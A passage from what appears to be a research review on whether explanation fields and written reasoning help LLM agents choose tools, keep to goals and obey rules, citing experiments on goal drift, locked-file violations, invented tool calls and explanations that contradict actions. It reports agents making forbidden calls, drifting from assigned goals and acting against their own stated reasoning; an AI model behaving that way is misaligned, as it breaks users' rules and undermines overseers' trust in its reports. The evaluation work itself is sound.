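Forced writing can also help. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, had DeepSeek V3.2 write programs to solve 400 visual puzzles with its built-in reasoning switched off. Removing a think tool from the stage that writes the program lowered the success rate from 57.5% to 51.75%. The agent still had structured fields to fill in, but these did not make up for the loss. Moghe and Chin note that they can't tell whether the extra tokens or the separate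 place to write made the difference. OpenAI reports in its guide to GPT-4.1, a model without built-in reasoning, that prompting the model to plan between tool calls raised its pass rate on software problems by 4%.

These gains come from hard problems and from models that had not already reasoned, as we would expect if a written explanation adds less once the model has reasoned elsewhere. But this doesn't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o also has no built-in reasoning, and forcing it to think still made it worse at customer service.

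### Whether it matters what the text says

If an explanation helps because of its content, an irrelevant sentence in its place should help less. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, using agents that played AlfWorld, a text game about household chores such as finding a spray bottle and putting it on the toilet. They changed the worked examples in the ReAct prompts, either moving all the thoughts to the start or replacing them with a placebo, a stock phrase unrelated to the task.

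| Model | Thoughts between actions | All thoughts first | Placebo thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% |

The GPT models did about as well with the placebo as with real thoughts, and better when the thoughts came first instead of between actions. Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the content of the thoughts nor their position between actions explains ReAct's success. The similarity of the examples to the task mattered far more. When both examples showed a different chore from the task, no model won more than 7% of its games.

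Claude 3 Opus does not fit this conclusion. Of 60 games in each condition, it won 34 with real thoughts and 18 with placebos, a drop of about three standard errors. GPT-4's rise from 14 wins to 22 is only about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. So the only model that won most of its games with the original prompt was also the only one that needed relevant thoughts. One model is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the content of thoughts is irrelevant to stronger models. The experiment also changed the agent's own thoughts only indirectly, by changing the thoughts in the examples.

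Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, shows which part of a call the text improves. Small models had to pick one of two to four functions and fill in its arguments, in 200 tasks. They wrote between 0 and 512 tokens of reasoning first. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | No reasoning | 32 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 44.0% | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Wrong function from the list | 30.5% | 1.5% | 28.0% |
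| Invented function | 3.0% | 2.5% | 18.0% |
| Right function, wrong arguments | 19.5% | 32.0% | 27.5% |
| No readable call | 3.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Reasoning for 32 tokens, about the length of a one-sentence explanation, nearly eliminated wrong choices of function but had no visible effect on the arguments. When the model picked the right function without reasoning, it got the arguments right in 44.0 out of 63.5 cases, or 69%. With 32 tokens of reasoning, it did so in 64.0 out of 96.0, or 67%. The two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison is rough. An explanation field usually comes after the function's name, so in this experiment it would have come too late to improve the choice of function.

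Two other small models also did best at 32 tokens, out of the six lengths tested, and got worse with more. Qi suggests a template that starts the reasoning with the function's name. This template matched the 64.0% and eliminated invented functions. Qi notes that models trained to reason at length may behave differently.

### Calls that the agent should not make

ToolBench and Qi's tasks reward an agent for finding the right call, so they can't show whether writing a reason makes a model more likely to act when it should do nothing. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with 296 tools in *The Reasoning Trap*. They wrote requests that needed a particular tool and then withheld it, so the only correct response was to say that the tool was missing.

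Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. One copy had to write its reasoning before each call, and another learned from the same data and rewards to call tools directly. With no tools available, the original model made up a tool in 34.8% of cases. Direct training raised this to 41.4%, and training with reasoning raised it to 90.2%. Telling the reasoning-trained model in the prompt not to use missing tools lowered its rate only to 87.5%.

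The model trained with reasoning also scored higher on ordinary tool tasks (0.45 against 0.28), so both its reasoning and how much more it learned may have contributed to the invented calls. A developer who adds an explanation field does not retrain the model. Yin and colleagues came closer to that situation by switching the built-in reasoning of Qwen3 models on and off. When only an irrelevant tool was available, reasoning raised the rate of wrong or invented calls from 36.2% to 56.8% in the 8B model and from 46.6% to 50.7% in the 32B model. With no tools available, the rates stayed below 10% in both models.

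Other studies describe how such errors arise. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a model with reasoning enabled did a calculation itself, got it wrong, and never ran the code that would have given the right answer. In another case, it concluded that a document was unavailable without trying to fetch it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested a remedy, asking models to reason about whether they need a tool before using one, but this did not selectively reduce unnecessary calls.

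Results on newer models and tasks are mixed. *NetConfArena* (2026), a test in which agents configure computer networks, found that switching on reasoning increased the share of empty or unrecognised actions in every model. In some runs the model wrote several actions in a turn when the software accepted only one. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), neither an added reasoning step nor built-in reasoning improved tool selection overall. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) found that reasoning made no detectable difference in one setting, but in another a model that always reasoned first chose the right action 88.0% of the time, against 70.7% without reasoning. When the model reasoned only about the half of the cases where it was least confident, it chose correctly 85.7% of the time.

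Task difficulty probably explains some of this disagreement. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) removed the thoughts from ReAct agents and found that the agents did better on simple, practical tasks and worse on complex ones. Anthropic's advice on when to use the think tool is consistent with this result, as are the losses Wei and colleagues found on functions with one parameter.

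None of the 2026 studies isolates the effect of an explanation field on the strongest models of late 2026. The evidence suggests that the effect is small and could either improve or worsen the choice of tool and arguments, so a developer who wants to know would have to measure it.

### A comparison to run on one's own agent

The test needs four versions of the same agent, which differ only in what the model writes after the tool's name:

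| Version | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| No field | The arguments |
| Explanation first | A reason, then the arguments |
| Explanation last | The arguments, then a reason |
| Filler first | An irrelevant sentence, then the arguments |

Comparing "explanation first" with "no field" measures the total effect of requiring explanations, and the other two versions are meant to show why that effect occurs. With "explanation last", the model reads the same description of the field, but the reason it writes can affect only later calls. If this version does as well as "explanation first", the order doesn't matter and the benefit comes from something else. If the filler version does as well as "explanation first", the content of the explanation doesn't matter.

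The developer can create the filler by adding a required field that permits only one value, such as a sentence about the history of bridges. This value should be as long as the average explanation, which the developer can measure in a short trial run. Li and colleagues used a similar control when they edited failed conversations. Making the agent's reply longer without adding facts corrected its next change to the database in 6.1% of cases, while adding the missing facts corrected it in 11.7%. Without the control, the team would have attributed the whole 11.7% to the facts.

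A field's description often contains advice, such as "which part of the user's request calls for this deletion". In that case, a fifth version should put the same advice in the system prompt and leave out the field. Otherwise the developer can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of writing the explanation, as with Anthropic's airline score.

Single calls are the best place to start. The developer saves the exact context before a call whose correct form is known, then has each version write that call. Scoring the tool's name and the arguments separately, as Qi did, shows which of them changed, if either did. The developer then tests whole tasks to capture any effect on later calls.

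A program should check the results wherever possible, for example by comparing the final state of the files with the correct one. If a language model has to judge, the developer should remove the explanations and shuffle the answers, so that the judge can't reward an agent for sounding thoughtful. The tasks should include some that need only one simple argument and some for which no available tool is suitable. The developer should tune the field's wording only on a separate set of tasks. The model, its reasoning setting and the rest of the prompt must stay the same throughout, and the developer should check in the logs that the model wrote the fields in the intended order.

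### How many tasks the comparison needs

Small effects need a great many tasks. Suppose that the true success rates are those of GPT-4o on ToolBench, $p_1 = 0.575$ without the field and $p_2 = 0.592$ with it. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If each version runs on its own independent set of tasks, each set needs

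$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.486}{0.017^2} \approx 13{,}200$$

tasks. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this number, because a task that both versions solve, or both fail, no longer adds noise. Only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If $d$ is the share of such tasks, the developer needs approximately

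$$n \approx \frac{7.85\, d}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

tasks, each run once with each version. If adding the field changes the outcome on 10% of tasks, about 2,700 are enough. If it changes 20%, the number is about 5,400. When the outcomes are unrelated, $d$ is 0.486 and the formula gives 13,200 again, so pairing saves nothing.

Qi's experiment shows how much easier a large effect is to detect. Thirty-two tokens of reasoning fixed 60 of the 200 calls and broke 20 others, so $d$ was high, at 40%. But the net gain was 20 points, which fewer than 80 tasks would have been enough to detect. Moghe and Chin detected a smaller effect by testing both versions on the same 400 puzzles. This pairing gave their estimate of 5.75 points a 95% interval from 2.5 to 9.0. With two separate sets of 400, the interval would have run from about −1 to 13 and would not have excluded zero.

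Repeating each task several times and averaging the results reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but ten runs of one task do not count as ten tasks. Wei and colleagues report spreads of 0.2 to 0.3 points for GPT-4o's average over three runs. These small spreads show that the agent scores about the same when it repeats the same tasks, but they don't measure how its score would change on different ones.

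Suppose a developer runs both versions on 200 tasks and the outcome differs on 10% of them. The developer then has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about six percentage points. If the two versions score the same, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4.4 to +4.4 points. That rules out a gain as large as Qi's, but it doesn't rule out any of the gains in Wei and colleagues' results.

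## Testing whether explanations keep the agent to its goal, plan and rules

An agent can make fifty tool calls, each with the right tool and correct arguments, and still be doing something the user did not ask for. To test whether explanations prevent this, we have to look at whole tasks and define what counts as staying aligned.

Suppose again that a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder. The user's goal is to find things easily and still have a working program. The agreed plan is to list the files, compare suspected duplicates, delete the redundant ones and run the program. One rule is not to touch anything in `backups`. The agent could follow the rule but skip the comparison, or follow the whole plan and still delete a file the user needed, so it makes sense to measure rules, plan and goal separately.

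### Measuring rules, plans and goals

Rules are the easiest to check, because a program can compare the agent's calls with a list of forbidden ones. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for 648 tasks and counts a run as a clean success only if the agent completes the task and makes no forbidden call. Requiring completion matters because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Eight models attempted each task four times, and on average 33.7% of a task's runs were clean successes. For 35 tasks, at least one run completed the task, but every run that did so broke a rule.

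For plans, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, define a score for coding agents. The standard plan for fixing a bug has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. Software assigns each of the agent's actions to a phase. With $\Phi$ for the set of planned phases and $S$ for the set of phases that occur, the score combines three fractions:

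$$\text{PPC} = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \text{POC} = \frac{\text{LIS}}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \text{PPF} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|}$$

PPC falls when the agent skips a phase, and PPF falls when it adds one. LIS is the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences come in the planned order. Plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three scores, $(\text{PPC} \cdot \text{POC} \cdot \text{PPF})^{1/3}$. An agent that only finds the code and patches it scores $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$. An agent that reads irrelevant files for forty steps between phases can still score 1, because only first occurrences count.

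It is harder to measure whether an agent serves the user's goal, because many different actions can serve it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in a *Technical Report* on goal drift, got round this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt tells the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The two goals call for different stocks, so the agent's purchases reveal which one it is pursuing. The team chose this setup partly to avoid relying on what models report about their own goals. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, use a version of the score that looks at the portfolio at time $t$:

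$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where $B$ is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, in stocks that fit the other goal, and in total. The score is 0 if all the money serves the assigned goal and 1 if all of it serves the other.

### Writing the goal again

The usual argument for restating the goal is that it puts the goal near the end of the context. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, describes how Manus, a general-purpose agent that his team built, keeps a file called `todo.md` during complicated tasks. The agent rewrites the list as it goes and ticks off what it has finished, which Ji calls "reciting its objectives into the end of the context". A typical task takes about 50 tool calls, and Ji expects a plan at the end of the context to influence the next action more than one far back. He gives no measurements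 to support this explanation.

An explanation that mentions the goal is a small recitation of it. But the agent updates Manus's list, while old explanations stay as they were, and this difference matters.

Experiments on reminders give the idea some support. Liu and colleagues tested four models on real software bugs, comparing runs where the software stated the standard plan once at the start with runs where it repeated the plan every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs with the reminders, but plan compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. The team reports that reminders stopped agents from pursuing side tasks such as exploring unrelated folders, a change that the compliance score would largely miss.

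Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested reminders on small open models that played the customer in τ-bench conversations. They measured how far each model's next-word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a reference for staying on goal. To find the level $D^*$ at which the divergence $D_t$ settles, they fitted

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t, \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

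Restating the customer's goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered that level from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model acting as judge also rated the replies 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale. The drift sometimes resumed after the reminder.

In both experiments, the software supplied the correct goal or plan. A model that fills in an explanation field writes its own version, which may be wrong. The experiments therefore support using reminders in general more than requiring explanations.

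An instruction can reduce drift even when it is far from the agent's latest actions in the context. Arike and colleagues compared a system prompt that plainly stated the goal with one that told the agent to pursue only that goal and use its whole budget on it. The stronger wording reduced drift significantly in every model they tested. A developer whose agent drifts should probably try stating the goal more clearly before adding an explanation field to every tool.

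### Why stating the goal may not be enough

If agents abandon plans because they lose track of them, they should do worse on later steps. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary ReAct loop. A run counted as following the plan if the agent completed, in the declared order, every step the checker could score, even if it took other actions in between. The models followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs on three benchmarks and in 42% to 68% on a fourth, and they followed longer plans less often.

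Longer plans would fare worse even if nothing faded, because there are more steps to miss. On Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, Qwen3.6 kept to 31.5% of its plans with four or five steps, about what we would expect if it carried out each step correctly 77% of the time. At that rate, it would keep to about 19% of plans with six or seven steps and 10% of those with eight to ten. It actually kept to 17.9% and 8.6%. On household tasks in AlfWorld, the drop was steeper than this calculation predicts (9.5% for six or seven steps, against an expected 23%). Fading could explain that, but so could harder tasks having longer plans.

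When Oota and colleagues made software enforce the structure of the plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on AlfWorld and from 36% to 44% on software bugs. The best method on AlfWorld carries out several candidate plans and keeps the most promising run, so extra attempts may account for part of the AlfWorld gain. Still, when code blocks each step until the previous one has finished, the model doesn't have to remember the order.

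Menon and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that reciting a goal keeps an agent on it, because their agents often identified the goal and drifted anyway. Most of the 2025 models they tested stayed on goal for 30 steps in the simulated fund, despite emails and news that pushed them away from it. But when these models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, many continued its drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with reasoning on, usually identified the correct goal but then struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests.

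One likely cause of drift is imitation. Arike and colleagues found that drift went along with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context. Ji reports that when the agent Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it starts repeating earlier actions because it sees them in its context. His remedy is to vary the wording and format of the record slightly. Requiring explanations may work against this remedy. After thirty sentences like "removing this duplicate tidies the folder", the agent may write another and remove a file that isn't a duplicate.

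Judging explanations one step at a time can also miss drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as emerging gradually from actions that are each plausible in context, so an agent could explain each action well and still drift.

### The file-lock experiment

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports the most informative experiment here. It tests whether written reasoning helps an agent obey a rule because the agent works something out as it writes, or because the text stays in the prompt as a record.

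Their agent operates a small file system with three log files and a file called `report.txt`, any of which may be locked. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave `report.txt` locked at the end. The first message lists the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file, and a message names the file but doesn't give its new state. For example, if `beta.log` started unlocked and the job has flipped its lock once, it is now locked. The agent can work this out from the history, which always stays in the prompt, or use one of its eight turns to check.

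Mouseli and Moayedi ran two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, they also varied how much of the agent's earlier text stayed in the prompt. The violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked one, counting only files that had not yet reached the archive:

| What the agent writes | What stays in the prompt | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
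|---|---|---|---|
| Command only | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning, then command | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning, then command | Commands and short notes | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Reasoning, then command | Everything | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Reasoning at each turn removed most of the violations, even when the software deleted that reasoning before the next turn. For Qwen3-8B, writing the reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, and keeping it lowered the rate by a further 0.5 points, which could be chance. Qwen3-8B also completed 74% to 76% of the tasks with reasoning, compared with 44% without it, so the agents were not avoiding violations by doing less.

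Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 112 illegal attempts on log files. In 106 of them, the last recorded state of the file was "locked" and no flip had followed, so losing count of the flips doesn't explain most of the attempts. When Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model about locks that had not changed, its answers were nearly perfect. It had the rule and the fact in its prompt and could report the fact on request, but it still moved the file. This gives some support to requiring explanations, because a good explanation field requires the model to relate its action to the user's instructions.

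### Whether the content of the reasoning matters

Mouseli and Moayedi next took 400 saved situations for each model and changed only the text that came before the command. As in the placebo test by Verma and colleagues, irrelevant text should work as well as real reasoning if the content doesn't matter. These are the violation rates, with the number of violations and attempts:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
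|---|---|---|
| None | 49% (21 of 43) | 40% (21 of 52) |
| A row of dots as long as the reasoning | 47% (27 of 58) | 40% (21 of 53) |
| Reasoning the model wrote for a different history | 82% (23 of 28) | 40% (10 of 25) |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32% (32 of 101) | 16% (20 of 128) |
| The model's own reasoning for this history | 6% (3 of 52) | 4% (2 of 46) |

The dots made no difference, so extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit. Reasoning taken from another history was fluent and on topic, but it described different locks and did not make attempts safer. A developer who read such text without the history could easily mistake it for useful reasoning.

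The correct table cut the violation rate per attempt by about a third for Qwen3-8B and by about 60% for Qwen3.5-9B, but it also led both models to make many more attempts, and they still did not apply the rule reliably. Qwen3-8B checked a file's lock 18 times with the table and 155 times without it, and it committed more violations in total (32 with the table, 21 without).

In another test, the team built pairs of histories that differed only in whether a log file was locked, had the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning. Neither model moved the locked file when it had the reasoning it wrote for the locked version. With the reasoning from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, close to the 45 in which the same reasoning led it to move the unlocked file. Qwen3.5-9B moved the file in 41 of 104 pairs whether it was locked or not. The agents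 acted on the reasoning and almost ignored the history that contradicted it.

The result does not hold in every case. In pairs where the background job had flipped the lock once, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. The swap also replaces all the reasoning at once, whereas resampling methods can test single sentences.

Mouseli and Moayedi also tried a smaller edit, changing only the explicit statements about the lock from "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse. This changed whether the agent moved the file in just one pair. One edited text given to Qwen3.5-9B contained the line "alpha.log: unlocked" but still concluded that the file should not be touched, and the model left the file alone. The action seems to depend more on the conclusion about what to do than on the facts listed before it. If explanations work the same way, "`settings_old.json`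 is a duplicate" will affect an agent's actions less than "compare the two files before deleting either".

### When old explanations go stale

The agent acts on what it has written, so an old explanation can do harm once the facts change. The short notes in this experiment are a good stand-in for explanations. The models wrote them in the visible reply, after reasoning and before the command. Keeping the notes from two or more earlier turns added about 200 tokens to Qwen3-8B's average prompt, so each note was probably one or a few sentences long.

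When the notes are correct, they help an agent that doesn't reason. In 400 saved decisions, keeping the notes cut violations from 5.25 to 1.5 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.0 for Qwen3.5-9B. Some of the improvement came from caution, since Qwen3.5-9B also made fewer of the legal moves that the task required (27 with the notes, 40 without).

To see what happens when a note becomes wrong, Mouseli and Moayedi chose 75 situations per model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. Then they announced that the background job had flipped that file's lock. Any attempt to move the file now breaks the rule. These are the numbers of such attempts out of 75:

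| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No notes, no fresh reasoning | 10 | 20 |
| Notes, no fresh reasoning | 31 | 17 |
| No notes, fresh reasoning | 19 | 13 |
| Notes and fresh reasoning | 21 | 1 |

When Qwen3-8B did no fresh reasoning, keeping the notes tripled its unsafe moves. With the notes but no announcement, it correctly moved the file 36 times. The announcement made the move unsafe but had little effect, as the agent still moved the file 31 times. Qwen3.5-9B, in contrast, made slightly fewer unsafe moves with the notes than without them.

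Fresh reasoning made both models respond more to the change, but Qwen3-8B still made 21 unsafe moves out of 75, which is a lot. In all 21, the job had flipped the same file's lock earlier in the task, and Qwen3-8B wrongly inferred whether the file was now locked. When the team reran the situations with the old and new wording, numbering the announcements ("Event after command 4") cut the unsafe moves from 26 to 13. The numbering made no clear difference to the agent without fresh reasoning.

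Past explanations should stay in the prompt only if the model reasons afresh before it acts, or if nothing they describe can have changed. Keeping them is fairly safe when the agent works alone in a folder, but not when it shares the folder with a colleague, another agent or a scheduled job, because "no other program uses this file" may be true at the third call and false by the thirtieth. The wording of the explanation field also matters, because an explanation that links an action to the user's request stays true for longer than one that describes the state of a file.

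Ji points out that changing even one earlier token makes the provider's cache useless from that point on, so deleting a stale explanation means processing all the later text again. Leaving the old text alone and appending a line such as "`settings.json` changed after call 12; earlier explanations about it may be out of date" avoids this. None of these studies tested such a line. The nearest evidence is the numbered announcements, which helped one model, and only when it reasoned.

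Removing old explanations can also lead the model to stop writing them. Mouseli and Moayedi also ran Qwen3-8B in a plain-text format, with an example session that had one sentence of reasoning before each command. When the software kept only the commands from earlier turns, the model wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in 87% of its turns, compared with 13% when the software kept the reasoning too. A required field prevents the model from omitting the explanation, but the model can still shorten it to two words.

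### How far this applies to a one-sentence field

This experiment differs widely from the usual use of an explanation field. Both models were small, and they wrote far more than a sentence. In the 400 saved situations, the median length of the reasoning was 1,717 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 162 for Qwen3.5-9B. The reasoning also came before the whole command, while an explanation field usually comes after the tool's name. The experiment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about reasoning before acting, but less about adding a short explanation, such as "it is a duplicate", to a call.

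The plain-text runs come closest to a one-sentence explanation because of the example the models saw, though the models could write more. In these runs, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 27.1% of attempts without reasoning and in 7.6% when it reasoned and kept the text. For a version of the model without the later stages of training, the rate fell from 32.6% to 18.9%. These results are encouraging, but they don't separate the effect of writing the reasons from the effect of keeping them.

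The benefit may be smaller in stronger models. In a test of five sizes of Qwen3, reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.5 points at 8 billion parameters and by 11.5 points at 14 billion, mainly because the larger model made fewer mistakes without reasoning. That trend may not hold for the best models of late 2026, which are much larger and usually reason anyway. I expect a one-sentence explanation field to do little to help those models follow rules, but none of these studies measures this.

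A developer can measure whether explanations keep an agent to its goal, plan and rules by running the four versions from the previous comparison on whole tasks. It is useful to add a fifth version, in which the model explains nothing and the software inserts the user's exact request before every call. If this works as well as the explanation, the benefit comes from the reminder, and the developer can get it without having the model paraphrase the request. In some tasks, a relevant fact should change halfway through. The developer should count violations per task as well as per attempt, since the table of locks lowered one figure while raising the other.

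Detecting a change in rare violations requires a large sample. Detecting a drop in the violation rate from 5% to 2.5% of attempts takes about 900 attempts with each version, according to the earlier formula for two independent sets. The real number is higher because attempts within one task resemble each other.

### Training a model to consult the rules

A developer can ask a model for an explanation that mentions the rules. A company that trains models can also train them to recall the relevant rule and reason about it before answering, a method Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024 as deliberative alignment. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes it as training models to reason over explicit safety principles before making safety-related decisions.

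*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains how the training examples come about. Each training prompt $p_i$ has a label for its safety category, and each category has a written policy $\pi$. A strong reasoning model receives the prompt together with the relevant policy and writes its reasoning $c_i$ and a response $r_i$:

$$(p_i, \pi) \;\longrightarrow\; (c_i, r_i)$$

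During training, the model learns from these examples to identify the policy that applies and to reason from it. The developer then no longer needs very long prompts that include every policy.

The file-lock results suggest why deliberative alignment might work. Qwen3-8B broke the rule when it didn't reason, even though the rule was in its prompt, so a model can have a rule available without applying it. Deliberative alignment trains models to apply rules. It also has the model reason before it answers, when the reasoning can still change what the model does, and developers don't each have to ask for that reasoning.

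Training a model to cite policies suits some rules better than others. A company can train a model on its policy about weapons, but not on one user's rule about a folder called `backups`, which first appears in the prompt. The training also depends on the teacher model, which writes the examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* finds that larger teacher models gave harmful responses to the training prompts less often. A model that has learned to cite policies will presumably cite them fluently even when it misapplies them, so a citation doesn't prove that the model followed the policy.

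### Explaining an action well for the wrong goal

Everything so far assumes the agent has understood the goal. Suppose the user who asked for a tidy folder wanted the files sorted into subfolders, but the agent took "tidy" to mean having fewer files. It deletes an old draft and writes, "Removing this draft leaves fewer files in the folder." The explanation matches the action and may be faithful, but it also repeats the misunderstanding shortly before the next decision. If recitation keeps an agent on its goal, here it will keep the agent on the wrong one.

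In the simulated fund, Menon and colleagues found that agents often wrote messages in line with the assigned goal while their portfolios drifted from it. The transcripts suggested that the prompt was ambiguous, because it did not explicitly tell agents to sell unsuitable stocks they already held. When the team added that requirement, GPT-5-mini went from following the goal imperfectly to following it consistently. The other models changed little, so ambiguity was only part of the cause. Menon and colleagues add that an agent might also interpret an unclear goal to suit preferences it already has.

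Following a plan can also lead an agent away from its goal. Liu and colleagues found that a plan missing its reproduction or validation phase did more damage than no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results exaggerate this effect, because the model began to write malformed tool calls under the changed plan. But the standard plan sometimes caused problems too. It required agents to reproduce the bug before fixing it, and some wrote a faulty test and then spent the task trying to pass it. Without the plan, the same models sometimes went straight to a correct fix. An agent trying to pass a faulty test could truthfully explain each step as helping the test pass, even if the step did not help fix the bug.

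A person can catch some misunderstandings by reading the explanations. A user who reads "Leaves fewer files in the folder" can spot the error at the first deletion. To make errors easier to catch, the explanation field can ask the model to quote the words of the request that call for the action, then state how it interprets them. The quotation keeps the original wording in view, and the user can correct the interpretation. The first explanation of a task is worth showing to the user even if nobody reads the rest.

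This would not have helped much in the simulated fund. An agent that buys profitable stocks "to maximise profits" is quoting the goal correctly. Its mistake is failing to sell other stocks, and because it makes no tool call when it doesn't sell, it gives no explanation to check. Arike and colleagues score this kind of drift separately, by comparing what the agent still holds at the end with what it holds in a run without the distraction. The equivalent check for the folder is to have the agent list each part of the request and the files it left untouched before it finishes, and to compare that list with the folder.

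## Checking that the action follows from the explanation

An agent's log contains both its explanations and its actions, so the easiest way to test an explanation is to check whether it is consistent with the action it accompanies. This doesn't require access to the model's internals or a second run.

The comparison has two steps, checking that the conclusion follows from the reasoning and checking that the action matches the conclusion. Suppose the user has told the agent to delete a file only if it duplicates another file and no program uses it. The agent writes, "`settings_old.json` is a duplicate, but the backup script reads it, so I should delete it," and deletes it. The action matches the conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning. An agent could also conclude that it should keep the file and then delete it anyway. A reviewer who compares only the conclusion with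 the action would catch the second error but not the first.

### The poker experiment

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured both steps in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker played entirely by language models. Poker suits this test because a program can work out which action a player's stated numbers imply. The relevant numbers are equity, which is the share of the pot that a hand should win on average, and pot odds, which are the cost of staying in divided by the pot including that payment. If the pot holds 50 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are $10/(50+10) = 0.167$.

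Wang tested whether the action matches the conclusion by having models reason step by step, write their decision on a separate line in a fixed format, and then give the action as JSON. One program read the decision line, and another searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one it found.

| Model | Mismatch, free text | Conclusions found | Mismatch, decision line | Conclusions found |
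|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few to measure | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

Most of the apparent gap was measurement error. A model thinking aloud mentions several possible actions, and the phrase search often picked one it had considered and rejected. The two Haiku figures seem to come from different prompts, judging by their sample sizes, so Flash-Lite gives the cleaner comparison, and it supports the same conclusion.

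The low mismatch rates are unsurprising, because a model that has just written "call" on one line only has to copy the word into the JSON on the next. The decision line is therefore a reliable guide to the action, but their agreement is not evidence of what produced the decision.

To test whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning, Wang had the models write four labelled lines: equity, pot odds, the rule and the decision. The rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one case, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. The threshold for raising was then

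$$0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217$$

and 0.42 is well above it, so the rule implied a raise. Haiku decided to call, explaining that the hand's "marginal strength" against several opponents did not justify raising. It then called, so a check of the action against the decision would have found nothing wrong.

This explanation may still be faithful, because the doubt about the hand that Haiku wrote down may be what kept it from raising. The check shows that the model did not follow its own rule, which is a different fault from misreporting its reasons.

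Haiku chose the reference action, which a program calculated from simulated deals, in 62.1% of 1,928 decisions. Of the 653 errors in which all four lines were readable, 37.8% involved an equity estimate that was off by more than 0.15, and 28.8% were close calls. In the remaining 33.4% (218 decisions), Haiku misapplied its rule. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied its rule in only 3.1% of all its decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku, and its errors came mostly from bad equity estimates.

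In 99.5% of the 218 cases where Haiku misapplied its rule, it acted more cautiously than the rule implied. Its stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, so these were not borderline cases. Wang attributes the errors to hedging, arguing that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions.

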